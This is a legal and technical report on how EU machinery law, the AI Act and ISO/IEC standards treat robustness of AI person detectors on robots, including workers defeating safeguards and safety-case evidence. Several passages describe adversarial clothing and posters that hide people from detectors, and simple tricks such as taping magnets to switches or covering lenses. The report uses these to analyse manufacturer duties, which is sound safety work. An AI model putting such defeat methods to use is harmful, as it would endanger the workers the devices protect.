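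Where the state of the art does not allow manufacturers to meet a requirement, they need only come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could point out that all nine defences tested against adversarial clothing failed, but the state of the art also includes light curtains and laser scanners, which do not have to recognise a person. This exception is therefore persuasive only where a conventional device could not do the job.

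### Whether a site's own worker is a third party

The clause on malicious attempts is new, since the 2006 Directive mentions only external influences. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 leaves the clause unchanged, although the European Commission must add requirements for AI to Annex III by August 2028. Neither regulation defines "third party".

In ordinary legal usage, a third party is outside a relationship between two others, here presumably the manufacturer and the company that uses the machine. An employee of that company would therefore not be a third party. Mattiuzzo and colleagues likewise distinguish operators from third parties when they write of equipment that protects "operators and third parties".

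However, these design duties fall on the manufacturer, and from its standpoint everyone else could be a third party, including employees. A rule that covered burglars but not a resentful maintenance technician, who can try out patterns on site, would leave out the person best placed to cause harm. This wider reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but a court could decide otherwise.

The definition of "third party" matters mainly for an employee who wants to hurt a colleague. A control system must withstand external influences, of which malicious attempts are only one example, and a pattern in front of a camera is an external influence whoever put it there. A worker who hides from the detector to get on with his job isn't malicious, because he wants the robot to keep running and expects no injury. The provisions on misuse and bypassing cover him without referring to third parties.

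### Motive and ease in the standards

Standards give designers more detailed guidance on defeat. ISO 12100 requires them to consider the possibility of defeat when they estimate risks, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a web page by Fortress Safety, which sells safety devices for machines. ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100 has a separate clause on unintended operator behaviour and foreseeable misuse. DGUV also cites ISO 12100 for the rule that protective devices must not hinder work unnecessarily.

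ISO 14119 deals with interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when somebody opens a guard door. It gives designers a four-step procedure that begins with basic rules for choosing and mounting the switch. For example, designers may use an uncoded contactless switch only if they can reasonably expect nobody to defeat it. Such a switch responds to any suitable piece of metal or any magnet, so a worker could defeat it by taping one to it.

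DGUV's guide then advises manufacturers to check repeatedly during design, with a future operator involved, whether the planned protection gives operators a reason to defeat it. If a reason remains, the manufacturer has to make defeat harder. IFA has developed a method for rating the incentive separately for each task on the machine, and a safety officer can use it on a phone beside the machine.

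ISO 14119 does not cover person detectors because, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery. Interlocking devices associated with guards*, the current edition applies only to interlocks. ISO 13849-1 has a wider scope, and Fortress Safety reports that its 2023 edition added requirements to minimise the motive for defeating safety functions. A stop triggered by a camera is a safety function, so these requirements would cover it.

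The Regulation also addresses one common motive for defeating a protective device, the need to work on a machine while it runs. If the work requires the device to be disabled, the manufacturer can provide a special operating mode. In this mode, dangerous movements are possible only while the worker holds down a control, and only under conditions that reduce the risk, such as low speed. A technician can then watch a robot at close range without having to trick the protective device.

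### How often workers defeat protective devices

The best-known figures come from a study of metalworking companies that Germany's accident insurers published in 2006, summarised in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006). Respondents to its 940 questionnaires, mainly safety engineers and inspectors, estimated on average that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. Inspectors also analysed 202 individual cases. On some machines, certain tasks were impossible without defeating a device, and operators considerably underestimated the added danger.

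Others have since quoted the combined 37% more broadly than the study allows. A DGUV announcement applied it to all stationary industrial machines, although the questionnaire had asked about devices. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) applies the figure only to devices, and adds that the problem is widespread on recent machines as well as old ones.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey of 839 people, almost 70% of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17.2%. The fall from 37% to 27.2% does not prove an improvement, because the newer figure counts machines instead of devices and covers all sectors. For wood and metal processing alone, the estimate was 39.6% of machines. Still, 57.3% of respondents believed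 that defeat had become rarer over the previous ten years.

The survey also asked how often workers defeat different kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Respondents who answered "frequently" | Respondents who answered "permanently" |
|---|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as doors with a switch | 39.1% | 6.3% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 27.7% | 4.4% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers and pressure mats | 13.6% | 1.3% |

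Protective devices are defeated least often, which DGUV attributes to their getting in the way less. When asked which tasks most often lead to defeat, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting, 52.1% setting up and 51.1% repair. Half knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of the defeat. In companies where managers tolerated it, 36.8% reported an accident caused by defeat, compared with 17.9% in other companies. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts the number of injuries from defeat in Germany at about 10,000 a year.

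These figures are all estimates from people who chose to answer, many of whom DGUV reached through trade fairs, safety seminars and social media. People who care about the problem were probably more likely to take part. British evidence is more limited. The safety regulator HSE found that managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools regarded defeat as normal, but warned that its small sample may not represent the industry. Even if the German estimates were double the true rate, workers would be defeating safeguards on about one machine in seven, so no manufacturer can call the behaviour unpredictable.

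Person detectors may reduce deliberate defeat. When DGUV asked which measures prevent it, the most common answer, chosen by 72.4%, was intelligent safeguards, a category that includes cameras able to distinguish people from machines. Respondents were expressing a hope, and had not necessarily worked with such devices. A detector removes a reason for defeat only if it doesn't also stop the robot for objects such as coat stands, since those stops give workers a new reason to defeat it.

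### A worker whose ordinary vest hides him

If an employer orders new safety vests and the detector stops recognising the people who wear them, nobody has deliberately defeated it. The employees are using the machine as intended, and may be required to wear the vests. The manufacturer therefore cannot treat the resulting misses as misuse, and the duty to keep people away from moving parts applies in full.

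The manufacturer could reply that nobody can test every garment on the market, or it could narrow the intended use, for instance by listing approved workwear in the instructions. Narrower instructions would still leave it responsible for other clothing, because employers change suppliers, cleaners and visitors bring their own clothes, and people forget their vests. These departures from the intended use are readily predictable, so they are foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer also has to cover.

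The requirement on protective equipment supports the same result less clearly, because its wording refers to constraints on the operator. That suggests thick gloves that make small buttons hard to press more than a vest that interferes with camera-based detection. The general duties are enough without it. The IIHS braking tests of 2025 gave manufacturers published evidence that reflective strips can coincide with a complete failure to brake for a person. A manufacturer that never tried such strips on its own detector would find it hard to call a similar failure unforeseeable.

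Manufacturers cannot foresee everything. If a manufacturer has tested a wide range of workwear and a new fabric still causes the detector to miss people, a court might accept that the manufacturer did what the state of the art allowed. The better argument against this defence is again that a conventional protective device would have stopped the robot.

### A worker who wants fewer stops

False alarms and correct stops both interrupt work, but they give workers different motives for defeating the detector. If false alarms stop the robot four times an hour and each restart takes two minutes, an eight-hour shift loses more than an hour. A correct stop can be just as unwelcome to a technician who needs to watch the gripper up close to find out why it keeps dropping parts.

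Covering the lens helps against both, and it is so easy and obvious that a manufacturer clearly has to foresee it. A software check that stops the robot when the lens is covered removes the advantage. Workers may then find subtler methods, such as covering only the corner of the lens that shows the coat stand or turning the camera a few degrees. The device has to withstand these too, at least the easy ones.

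Adversarial clothing is the disputed case of foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers can argue that it is not readily predictable, because there seem to be no reported cases of a worker wearing it near a robot, and using tape or asking for a higher detection threshold takes less effort. The clothing also does not prevent false alarms, since it hides the wearer but not a coat stand that the detector mistakes for a person.

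DGUV's guide, by contrast, counts every bypass as defeat, whatever the means. On this view, it has to be predictable that workers will try to get rid of the stops, and the surveys leave little doubt that they will. Adversarial clothing would also suit the technician at the gripper, because it suppresses exactly the stops that he himself causes. Door switches are a close parallel. Workers often defeat them with a spare actuator, the part normally fixed to the door, and a few respondents to the German survey even reported that manufacturers had delivered machines with such spares. A patterned jacket kept beside the robot could be used in the same way.

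The argument about means is more convincing for a pattern that someone would have to compute specially, while the argument about behaviour becomes more convincing once a working garment is easy to obtain. Either way, the manufacturer has to deal with the motive for defeat. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) traces most defeat to weaknesses in a machine's protective design, which make operators feel harassed by the protection. Choosing a low confidence threshold for a person detector therefore needs more care, because the additional needless stops strengthen the motive to disable the detector altogether.

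The employer remains responsible even if the manufacturer has foreseen the defeat. DGUV describes a fatal accident at a glass grinding machine from which somebody had removed the light barrier. A court sentenced the company's management to imprisonment and a fine for grossly negligent killing because management had tolerated the removal. According to the guide, a manufacturer can also be held to account if its protective design was unsuitable for the work.

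### A saboteur from outside

An outsider wearing an adversarial shirt mainly endangers himself. To injure somebody else, he would have to hide that person from the detector, for instance by selling the company vests printed with an adversarial pattern or by hanging a poster with such a pattern in the camera's view. Researchers have built patches for clothing and patches for placement elsewhere in the scene.

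The Regulation's rules on corruption do not fit this attack well. They require manufacturers to protect critical software and data, and the hardware that gives access to them, but a poster changes none of these. The relevant provision is therefore the one on malicious attempts, which requires the control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks".

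Manufacturers can argue that both qualifications exclude the poster. Someone inside the hall could more easily and reliably loosen a bolt or push a pallet into the robot's path. Patterns computed without the detector's weights often fail, and an attacker would have no safe way to test one. This argument is strong for a robot behind a locked factory gate.

The case for treating deliberate attacks as unforeseeable is weaker where strangers come close to the machine every day, as they do with a delivery robot in a hospital corridor or a cleaning robot in a railway station. Someone can hang up a harmless-looking poster there without breaking in, and be far away when the accident happens. A manufacturer that sells one detector for both restricted and public sites would have to plan for public sites or exclude them in the instructions. If it excludes them, it also has to consider whether customers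 will predictably use the robot there anyway.

### Published patterns and clothing on sale

Researchers have published adversarial patterns, and some fashion labels advertise garments meant to confuse recognition software. There seem to be no published tests of such garments against a protective device for machines. The patterns and garments still change the legal position in several ways.

Once a pattern is published, anyone who wants to defeat a detector can print it instead of computing their own. That brings the pattern closer to the readily available aids in DGUV's reading of "easy". Manufacturers of person detectors also have little excuse for not knowing about it, because they can be expected to follow research on how their detectors fail. Someone who buys a patterned garment for its colours and wears it to work is in the same position as the worker in the new vest.

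The strongest reply is that a published pattern may not work on a particular manufacturer's network. Patterns made for public detectors mostly failed on the four cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested with printed signs. But the manufacturer can check this by printing the same patterns and filming people wearing them. If a widely available pattern works, the manufacturer knows of a specific, easy way to defeat its product. If none works, it has evidence that defeating the product with clothing is difficult, although a new pattern could change that.

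What counts as foreseeable therefore changes over time. European product rules apply to each unit when the manufacturer first supplies it, so for a detector sold in 2030 the manufacturer has to account for patterns that appeared after the first units left the factory in 2027. For units already in use, DGUV derives a duty to monitor the product from German liability law, which includes noticing when customers use machines with defeated protection and acting on it. This duty would clearly apply if a pattern that works against a popular detector spread online, and the manufacturer might have to issue an update or warn its customers.

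A manufacturer can reasonably be expected to test published designs, garments on sale and the customer's workwear, but not every conceivable pattern is now foreseeable. A pattern computed from stolen weights for one particular hall requires much more of the attacker, and is better treated as a malicious attempt whose relevance depends on the site.

### The United States

American workplace safety law places the duty mainly on the employer. According to an article in the National Law Review, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes. An employer cannot transfer its obligations to a supplier or an algorithm. The article concludes that AI vision systems can supplement the required physical guards but not replace them. That conclusion is stricter than OSHA's general rule on machine guarding, which lists electronic safety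 devices among its examples of guarding methods.

According to Fortress Safety, the US machine safety standard ANSI B11.0 also addresses the motive for defeat. State product liability law usually determines whether a manufacturer must compensate a worker who disabled or deceived a detector. State courts often consider whether the misuse was foreseeable, so surveys of defeat and published adversarial patterns could become evidence in American lawsuits too.

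## What standards and EU rules require on robustness

European law requires a machine's control system to withstand disturbances and foreseeable attacks, and more detailed rules for AI are due by August 2028. But no law or standard sets a limit on the share of people a detector may miss when somebody wears an adversarial patch, so the manufacturer, and in many cases an independent assessor, has to decide how much robustness is enough.

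### What applies when

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force and took machinery out of the direct reach of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date on which new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation must start to apply |

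Certificates issued under the 2006 Directive, such as exida's for the Sonair sensor, remain valid until they expire. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a certified product must still meet any new requirements that apply to it. Its manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate limited to cyber safety, AI safety or both.

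For about eighteen months, from January 2027 to August 2028, a person detector has to meet the existing requirements of the EU's Machinery Regulation but not the additional ones for AI. Besides the clause on external influences and malicious attempts, Annex III of the regulation requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A light curtain with a broken transmitter gives a stop command, but a detector that misses workers in dust without signalling a fault neither remains effective nor stops the machine. The manufacturer therefore needs a monitor that detects the dust, or a second sensor that still works in it. Annex III also forbids operators from changing settings if this could create a hazard, which would apply to an operator who raises the detector's confidence threshold to get fewer stops.

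### When an independent body has to check the detector

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses compliance itself and then applies the CE marking. Annex I of the Regulation lists products with stricter rules, which may require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. In a type examination, for instance, the notified body studies the technical documents and a specimen of the product.

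Products in Part A of the list require a notified body. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and similar systems that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. The manufacturer of such a device does not need a notified body if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Using one is voluntary, but a product that meets it is legally presumed to comply.

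| How the detector reaches the customer | If the network counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a protective device | Notified body compulsory | Notified body needed unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Built by a robot maker into its own robot | Notified body compulsory, for the detector only | The robot maker can assess it alone |

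The dispute over "self-evolving" currently makes little practical difference for a detector sold separately. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards under the Regulation address AI yet. Standards bodies and the Commission are reviewing about 670 machinery standards, and the Commission plans to restrict their legal effect where they leave gaps on AI. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid assessment by a notified body by applying ISO 13849-1, which has no specific requirements for AI.

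The dispute matters most for a robot maker that develops its own detector. Industrial robots are not on the Annex I list, so if the network does not count as self-evolving, nobody outside the company has to examine it before sale.

### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most detectors learn only during development, and the manufacturer then freezes their weights. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and lawyers and certifiers disagree over whether the term covers these detectors.

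On the narrow reading, only a system that can change after sale is self-evolving. The recitals of the European Union's regulation, which explain its purpose, support this. Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from compulsory assessment, and a frozen network can no longer learn. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its life. The AI Act has a similar concept, "adaptiveness". Matheson's *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system* explains that this means an ability to learn that lets a system's behaviour change while in use.

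The broad reading starts from the second half of the same exemption, which requires that the software also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A detector learns to recognise a kneeling worker from pictures rather than being programmed to do so. Recital 54 lists data dependency and opacity among the reasons for compulsory assessment, and both describe a frozen network well. In an article carried by Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek supports this reading, arguing that the ability to respond to unfamiliar patterns is what matters, whenever the system acquired it. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) goes further and states, without discussing frozen networks, that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified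 body.

The narrow reading is closer to the wording. Recital 54 cites data dependency and opacity as reasons for listing self-evolving systems, but a system can have both properties without evolving. The broad reading, which includes frozen networks, better reflects the risk, because a frozen network can miss a worker for reasons that neither its maker nor an inspector can find in the program.

A detector that keeps adjusting its weights to the customer's hall is self-evolving on either reading. If engineers instead retrain the network at the manufacturer's office and send out an update, the detector would probably not count as self-evolving on the narrow reading, because its behaviour changes through a human decision. The manufacturer would still have to cover planned updates in its risk assessment.

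There is no official ruling yet. An editorial group is writing a guide to the Regulation that will cover AI. The European Commission has confirmed that the guide will not be binding, and the April 2026 minutes record no position on frozen networks. In a dispute about seat belts at the same meeting, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text whatever was in the guide. Until a court decides, a robot maker that relies on the narrow reading risks selling robots without an assessment that turns out to be compulsory.

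The choice of reading also affects accident investigations. Annex III requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year if the system has self-evolving behaviour and is designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. On the narrow reading, this requirement might not apply to a frozen detector, so investigators could lack the scores and images that would show why it missed somebody.

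### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* gives two conditions for AI in products to count as high-risk. The system must be a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU's listed product laws, and it must be subject to third-party assessment.

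High-risk systems must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric was used. A detector's maker could meet that duty by reporting average precision, which might hide a complete failure to detect people lying down.

On robustness, Article 15 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from its surroundings or its interaction with people. It lists technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as a possible measure. Dust, a kneeling mechanic and reflective strips on new overalls all fall under the robustness requirement because nobody intends them to deceive the detector.

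The cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change a system's output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. These expressly include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. A vest that a saboteur has printed with a computed pattern is such an input. If a worker wears one to avoid machine stops, it is unclear whether he counts as a third party, as it is under the Machinery Regulation, but the vest would still fall under the general duty of resilience.

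Article 15 does not specify a maximum attack success rate, a patch size or a test method. But its reference to redundancy makes it harder for a manufacturer to call a camera-only detector "as resilient as possible" when it could have added a laser scanner.

The 2026 amendment left Article 15 unchanged but added a provision elsewhere in the AI Act under which products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provision does not cover accuracy or robustness. It could still allow a maker to satisfy the cybersecurity rule on adversarial examples largely with measures against hacking, which do nothing against a printed pattern.

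### How the 2026 amendment moved machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists related product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by Section B, and the high-risk requirements bind their manufacturers only through the product law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a person detector on a robot no longer has to meet Article 15 directly.

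In return, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block a draft within two months, or four if the period is extended. The new requirements must reflect Article 15 and the Act's other technical requirements, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

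The word "reflect" allows the Commission to copy Article 15's general wording or adapt it to machinery, for instance by requiring tests with clothing and postures that occur at work. EUROGIP, which reports on occupational safety in Europe, expects the effect to depend on the exact content of the requirements.

The amendment also provides that, until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that meets the relevant AI Act standards is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements. This is of limited use while the AI Act standards are themselves late, and the amendment gives their delay as a reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules. The presumption also covers few AI requirements until the delegated acts apply.

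Member states may meanwhile allow developers to test AI in machinery under real-world conditions before sale, to check it against the AI Act's requirements. A state must first adopt a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission. For a person detector, such tests could provide the evidence from factories that most published studies lack.

The new requirements will cover only detectors that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and that classification still depends on third-party assessment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft of May 2026, a manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by applying harmonised standards and assessing the product itself. A detector sold separately would therefore be high-risk even if its network is frozen. A frozen detector built into the maker's own robot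 would probably not be high-risk on the narrow reading of "self-evolving", in which case the future robustness rules would not apply to it.

### What manufacturers and trade unions say

Manufacturers objected mainly to duplicated work. Before the amendment, the maker of a robot with an AI safety component faced requirements under two laws. EUROGIP expects that one assessment will now usually be enough. According to Mondaq, some companies had also hoped that applying harmonised standards would take their products out of the high-risk category. The Commission received many position papers requesting a delay to the Machinery Regulation's cyber safety rules, including the clause on malicious attempts, until those rules were aligned with the Cyber Resilience Act. In April 2026 the Commission expected no delay.

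*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published in Social Europe, sets out the unions' criticism. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. The article calls the period until August 2028 a limbo in which manufacturers can rely on standards, although standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

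The amendment that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the high-risk rules for all AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery any earlier under Section A. But the move could prolong the wait, because Article 15 already exists and the delegated acts still have to be written. If the Commission is late, machinery will still have no AI-specific robustness rules after August 2028.

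Social Europe also argues that the Machinery Regulation contains no AI obligations equivalent to those of the AI Act. This is true of data quality and adversarial examples, but the Regulation does set rules for self-evolving systems, including record-keeping requirements. The unions' concern therefore applies most to frozen networks, which may fall outside those rules.

A narrower definition of "safety component" could also exclude some systems. The amendment exempts AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or convenience, but not AI whose failure would endanger people. A detector that stops a robot is clearly a safety component. The classification is less certain for a detector sold as an assistance system in addition to light barriers, as Fraunhofer IKS describes its own, because the barriers may still protect people when the detector fails.

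### Standards on AI and functional safety

International standards are binding only if a law or contract refers to them, although courts and notified bodies may use them as evidence of the state of the art. A full international standard can contain requirements and has passed the widest vote among national members. A technical specification can also contain requirements, but it covers a subject on which agreement or experience is still incomplete. A technical report provides information and contains no requirements.

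ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, defines systematic failure in a way that also fits printed patterns. It classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. A person detector that triggers a stop by itself is at the most demanding level, while an AI system kept fully separate from the safety function is at the least demanding. The report also sorts AI technology into three groups: technology that can be developed under existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods to make up for gaps in those standards, and technology for which no known methods are sufficient. A neural detector belongs in the middle group at best. The report describes attacks that use hostile inputs and possible countermeasures, but it sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

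The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this advice into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. The series is still a draft, so its wording can change, and manufacturers cannot yet claim conformity with a final version.

### Standards on the robustness of neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 deals with robustness itself. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a full standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove a property for every input in a defined range instead of testing samples. One such property is stability, which can be written as

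for every input x′ in the range D around x: the network's decision on x′ = its decision on x

For a person detector, x could be a picture of a worker and the decision could be "person present". The user of the standard chooses D. If D allows each colour value to change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, a proof covers slight noise but no printed pattern. To cover a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, D would have to include every combination of the patch's 5,292 colour values, at every position on the worker. ObjectSeeker's certificates have this form.

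Two manufacturers could therefore both apply Part 2 correctly and make very different claims, so an assessor needs to know the range D and the share of pictures for which the proof succeeded. A third part, on statistical methods, has been in preparation.

### Standards for protective sensors

IEC 61496 covers protective devices that detect people without contact. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 covers light curtains and Part 3 covers laser scanners. The standard also sets pass criteria for disturbed conditions. For example, a laboratory shines incandescent, fluorescent or flashing light at a light curtain. Under moderate interference the device has to keep working normally, and under stronger interference it may stop the machine but must not fail dangerously.

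The vision parts of IEC 61496 are technical specifications. IEC TS 61496-4-2 applies to cameras that watch a known pattern, and IEC TS 61496-4-3 applies to stereo cameras. Neither gives a procedure for approving a neural network trained to detect people, so a manufacturer cannot use them to show that such a network is robust.

IEC TS 62998-1, from 2019, has a wider scope, covering safety-related sensors and combinations of sensors for which a product standard is missing or insufficient. It links the permitted miss rate to the frequency of demands. The IEC's 2026 draft, due to replace it, adds limits for environmental interference.

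The limits in these two documents are the closest thing to a numerical pass mark for a person detector, but they apply to the overall probability of a miss. A detector that missed everyone wearing an adversarial shirt could therefore meet them if the manufacturer assumed that such shirts were rare enough.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it asks about disturbed or hostile inputs | Pass mark for patches |
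|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Withstand external influences and foreseeable malicious attempts | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law, but no longer directly applicable to machinery | Resilience to errors and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples | None |
| Delegated acts on AI in machinery | To apply by 2 August 2028 | Must reflect Article 15 | Not yet known |
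| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, advisory | Describes attacks and countermeasures | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Draft | Requirements in preparation | None in force |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 | Published, voluntary | Methods for testing or proving robustness within a range the user chooses | None |
| IEC 61496-1 to 61496-3 | Published, voluntary | Tests with interfering light and other disturbances | None |
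| IEC TS 61496-4-2 and 4-3 | Published technical specifications, voluntary | Requirements for cameras that detect without recognising people | None |
| IEC TS 62998-1 | Published technical specification, voluntary | Required detection probability under stated conditions | None |
| IEC draft of 2026 | Draft | Limits for environmental interference, requirements on security | None in force |

Another draft standard, EN 50742, is meant to support the Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption and on the reliability of control systems. Its target publication date was October 2026, according to the April minutes. Its subject is protection against corruption, which suggests that it covers tampering with software and data more than patterns placed in front of a camera.

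A pass criterion for patches would be harder to write than a light test. The cylinder used to test a light curtain stays equally hard to detect over the years, but a reference patch becomes less effective as newer detectors replace the network it was made for, as retests of the 2019 patch showed. A standard could instead require the assessor to obtain the detector's weights, compute new patterns of a stated size and film people wearing them.

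## Using robustness evidence in a safety case

No standard sets a pass mark for resistance to adversarial patches, so a manufacturer has to argue that its person detector is safe enough, and an assessor has to judge the argument. A safety case is this argument written out with its evidence. Writing it out exposes weak points, because each test result has to support a particular claim, and a high benchmark score often supports a much weaker claim than the manufacturer hopes.

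### Claim, conditions, evidence and defeaters

The claim is a statement of what the device does and how reliably. Conditions of use limit the claim to certain places, people and circumstances, and the evidence consists of tests, calculations and records. A defeater is something that would invalidate the argument if it were true.

Some defeaters contradict the claim. If a film shows the detector missing a kneeling worker in every image, the manufacturer can answer the objection only by changing the product or the claim. Other defeaters leave the claim without support. For example, a test set with no kneeling workers isn't evidence that the detector misses them, and the manufacturer can answer the objection by filming some and testing the detector on the images.

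*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) is a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, supervised partly by the Swedish research institute RISE. It presents a small safety case for a camera that watches a gate in front of a rotating machine and unlocks it only for people it recognises. The case uses goal structuring notation, which breaks a top claim into smaller ones and links each to its context, assumptions and evidence. One of the five smaller claims is that the control logic keeps people safe when the network is uncertain. The evidence is a program rule that opens the gate only if the network recognises an authorised person with a score of at least 0.95. The layout lists assumptions but has no place for defeaters, so a reader has to find them.

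### A worked case for a robot that slows down

In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a prototype for factories, the robot arm slows when somebody enters a middle zone and stops when somebody enters the inner one. In an example with invented numbers, the middle zone is 2 metres wide, the camera takes ten images a second, and the arm needs half a second to slow down. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses the zone in 1.25 seconds, which leaves the detector 0.75 seconds, or seven images, to find him.

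The manufacturer claims that the arm slows down before a person reaches the inner zone, with less than one dangerous failure in a million hours (PL d). The claim covers trained staff on foot in company overalls, in one named hall with lighting of at least 300 lux.

The first evidence is an AP of 95% on clean images from the hall, which shows that the network can tell people from the background. But the claim is about whether the detector, running at a fixed threshold, detects people entering the zone, and AP doesn't measure this. A better test is to film people walking in and count an entry as missed if the detector produces no box in any of the seven images. The assessor can then raise the known causes of misses one at a time.

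| Challenge | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The training pictures came from other halls | Filmed entries in this hall, with none of its pictures used in training |
| Lamps fail, dust rises or the lens gets dirty | Filmed entries at the worst permitted conditions, and proof that a monitor stops the arm beyond them |
| People kneel, lie down or carry boxes | Separate results for each posture and degree of occlusion, with about 300 independent entries in each group to show a miss rate below 1% |
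| The employer buys new workwear | Filmed entries in every approved garment, including reflective strips |
| Somebody wears an adversarial pattern | Filmed entries in garments that an independent team computed with the detector's weights and its defences |
| One miss makes the next more likely | Miss rates counted by entry, not by image |
| Workers cover or turn the camera | Attempts to defeat the device with tape, cloth and a few degrees of rotation |

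The manufacturer can probably answer the challenge about light, because a light sensor can stop the arm below 300 lux, so the tests only have to cover brighter scenes. A condition is weaker if nothing enforces it, as with a rule against running. If a worker runs at 3 metres per second, the detector has one or two images instead of seven, so the manufacturer would have to widen the zone or test the detector on running workers.

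Postures are harder, since no list of them is complete, but the manufacturer can measure the ones on the list and add a second sensor for the rest. The adversarial pattern is most likely to defeat the claim. One printed outfit beat each of nine published defences in at least 65% of images, so a manufacturer should expect the filmed test to go badly. If it does, more testing would not help, and the claim could survive only with another sensor that detects the wearer or a well-supported argument that such clothing will hardly ever appear.

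### What three published cases tested

The Chalmers thesis reports an accuracy of about 97% for the best versions of its network, but this measures how well the network identifies people, not how well it detects them. The network sorts each picture into one of four classes, three named people and "unknown", and most of the pictures show the three people. The important error for safety is letting in someone without permission. The thesis sets a limit of 1% for this error, but its results table lists only accuracy and other averages over all classes.

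The test set was too small to confirm the limit anyway. It held about 180 of the 1,800 pictures, and about 30 of those 180 belonged to the "unknown" class. Even if the network had made no errors on those 30, its true error rate for that class could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

The 1% limit is also too high for PL c, the rating the students assigned to the function. They expected about ten uses a year. If all ten were attempts by unauthorised people, 1% would mean one wrong admission in ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls in the PL a band. Their initial risk assessment had called for the stricter PL d, but they lowered the requirement after counting the fence and the AI-controlled gate as protective measures. The lower rating therefore depended partly on the recognition system it applied to.

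Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson varied the light, the background and people's positions while taking the pictures, but had no separate test set from another place. They excluded hostile inputs by assuming that nobody attempts external manipulation. This is a serious gap for a gate meant to keep people out, since an intruder could hold up a photograph of an authorised colleague. They acknowledge most of the limits and call the system a conceptual demonstration, not a certifiable product.

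The Fraunhofer team came closer to a protective stop. Kurzidem and colleagues start from the requirement that a forceful collision between arm and person must be improbable, and derive from it a sufficiently low miss rate within the stated conditions. Their detector missed 25.18% of the people on the hard test set, so they proposed combining nine successive images:

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004

This probability is below 10⁻⁵, the hourly limit for PL b, but it applies to each series of images, not each hour. With 20 entries an hour, it would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is only PL a. The team points out that the calculation also requires the images to be independent. Its own picture of a person tying a shoe is a defeater for that assumption, because he stays bent over for all nine images.

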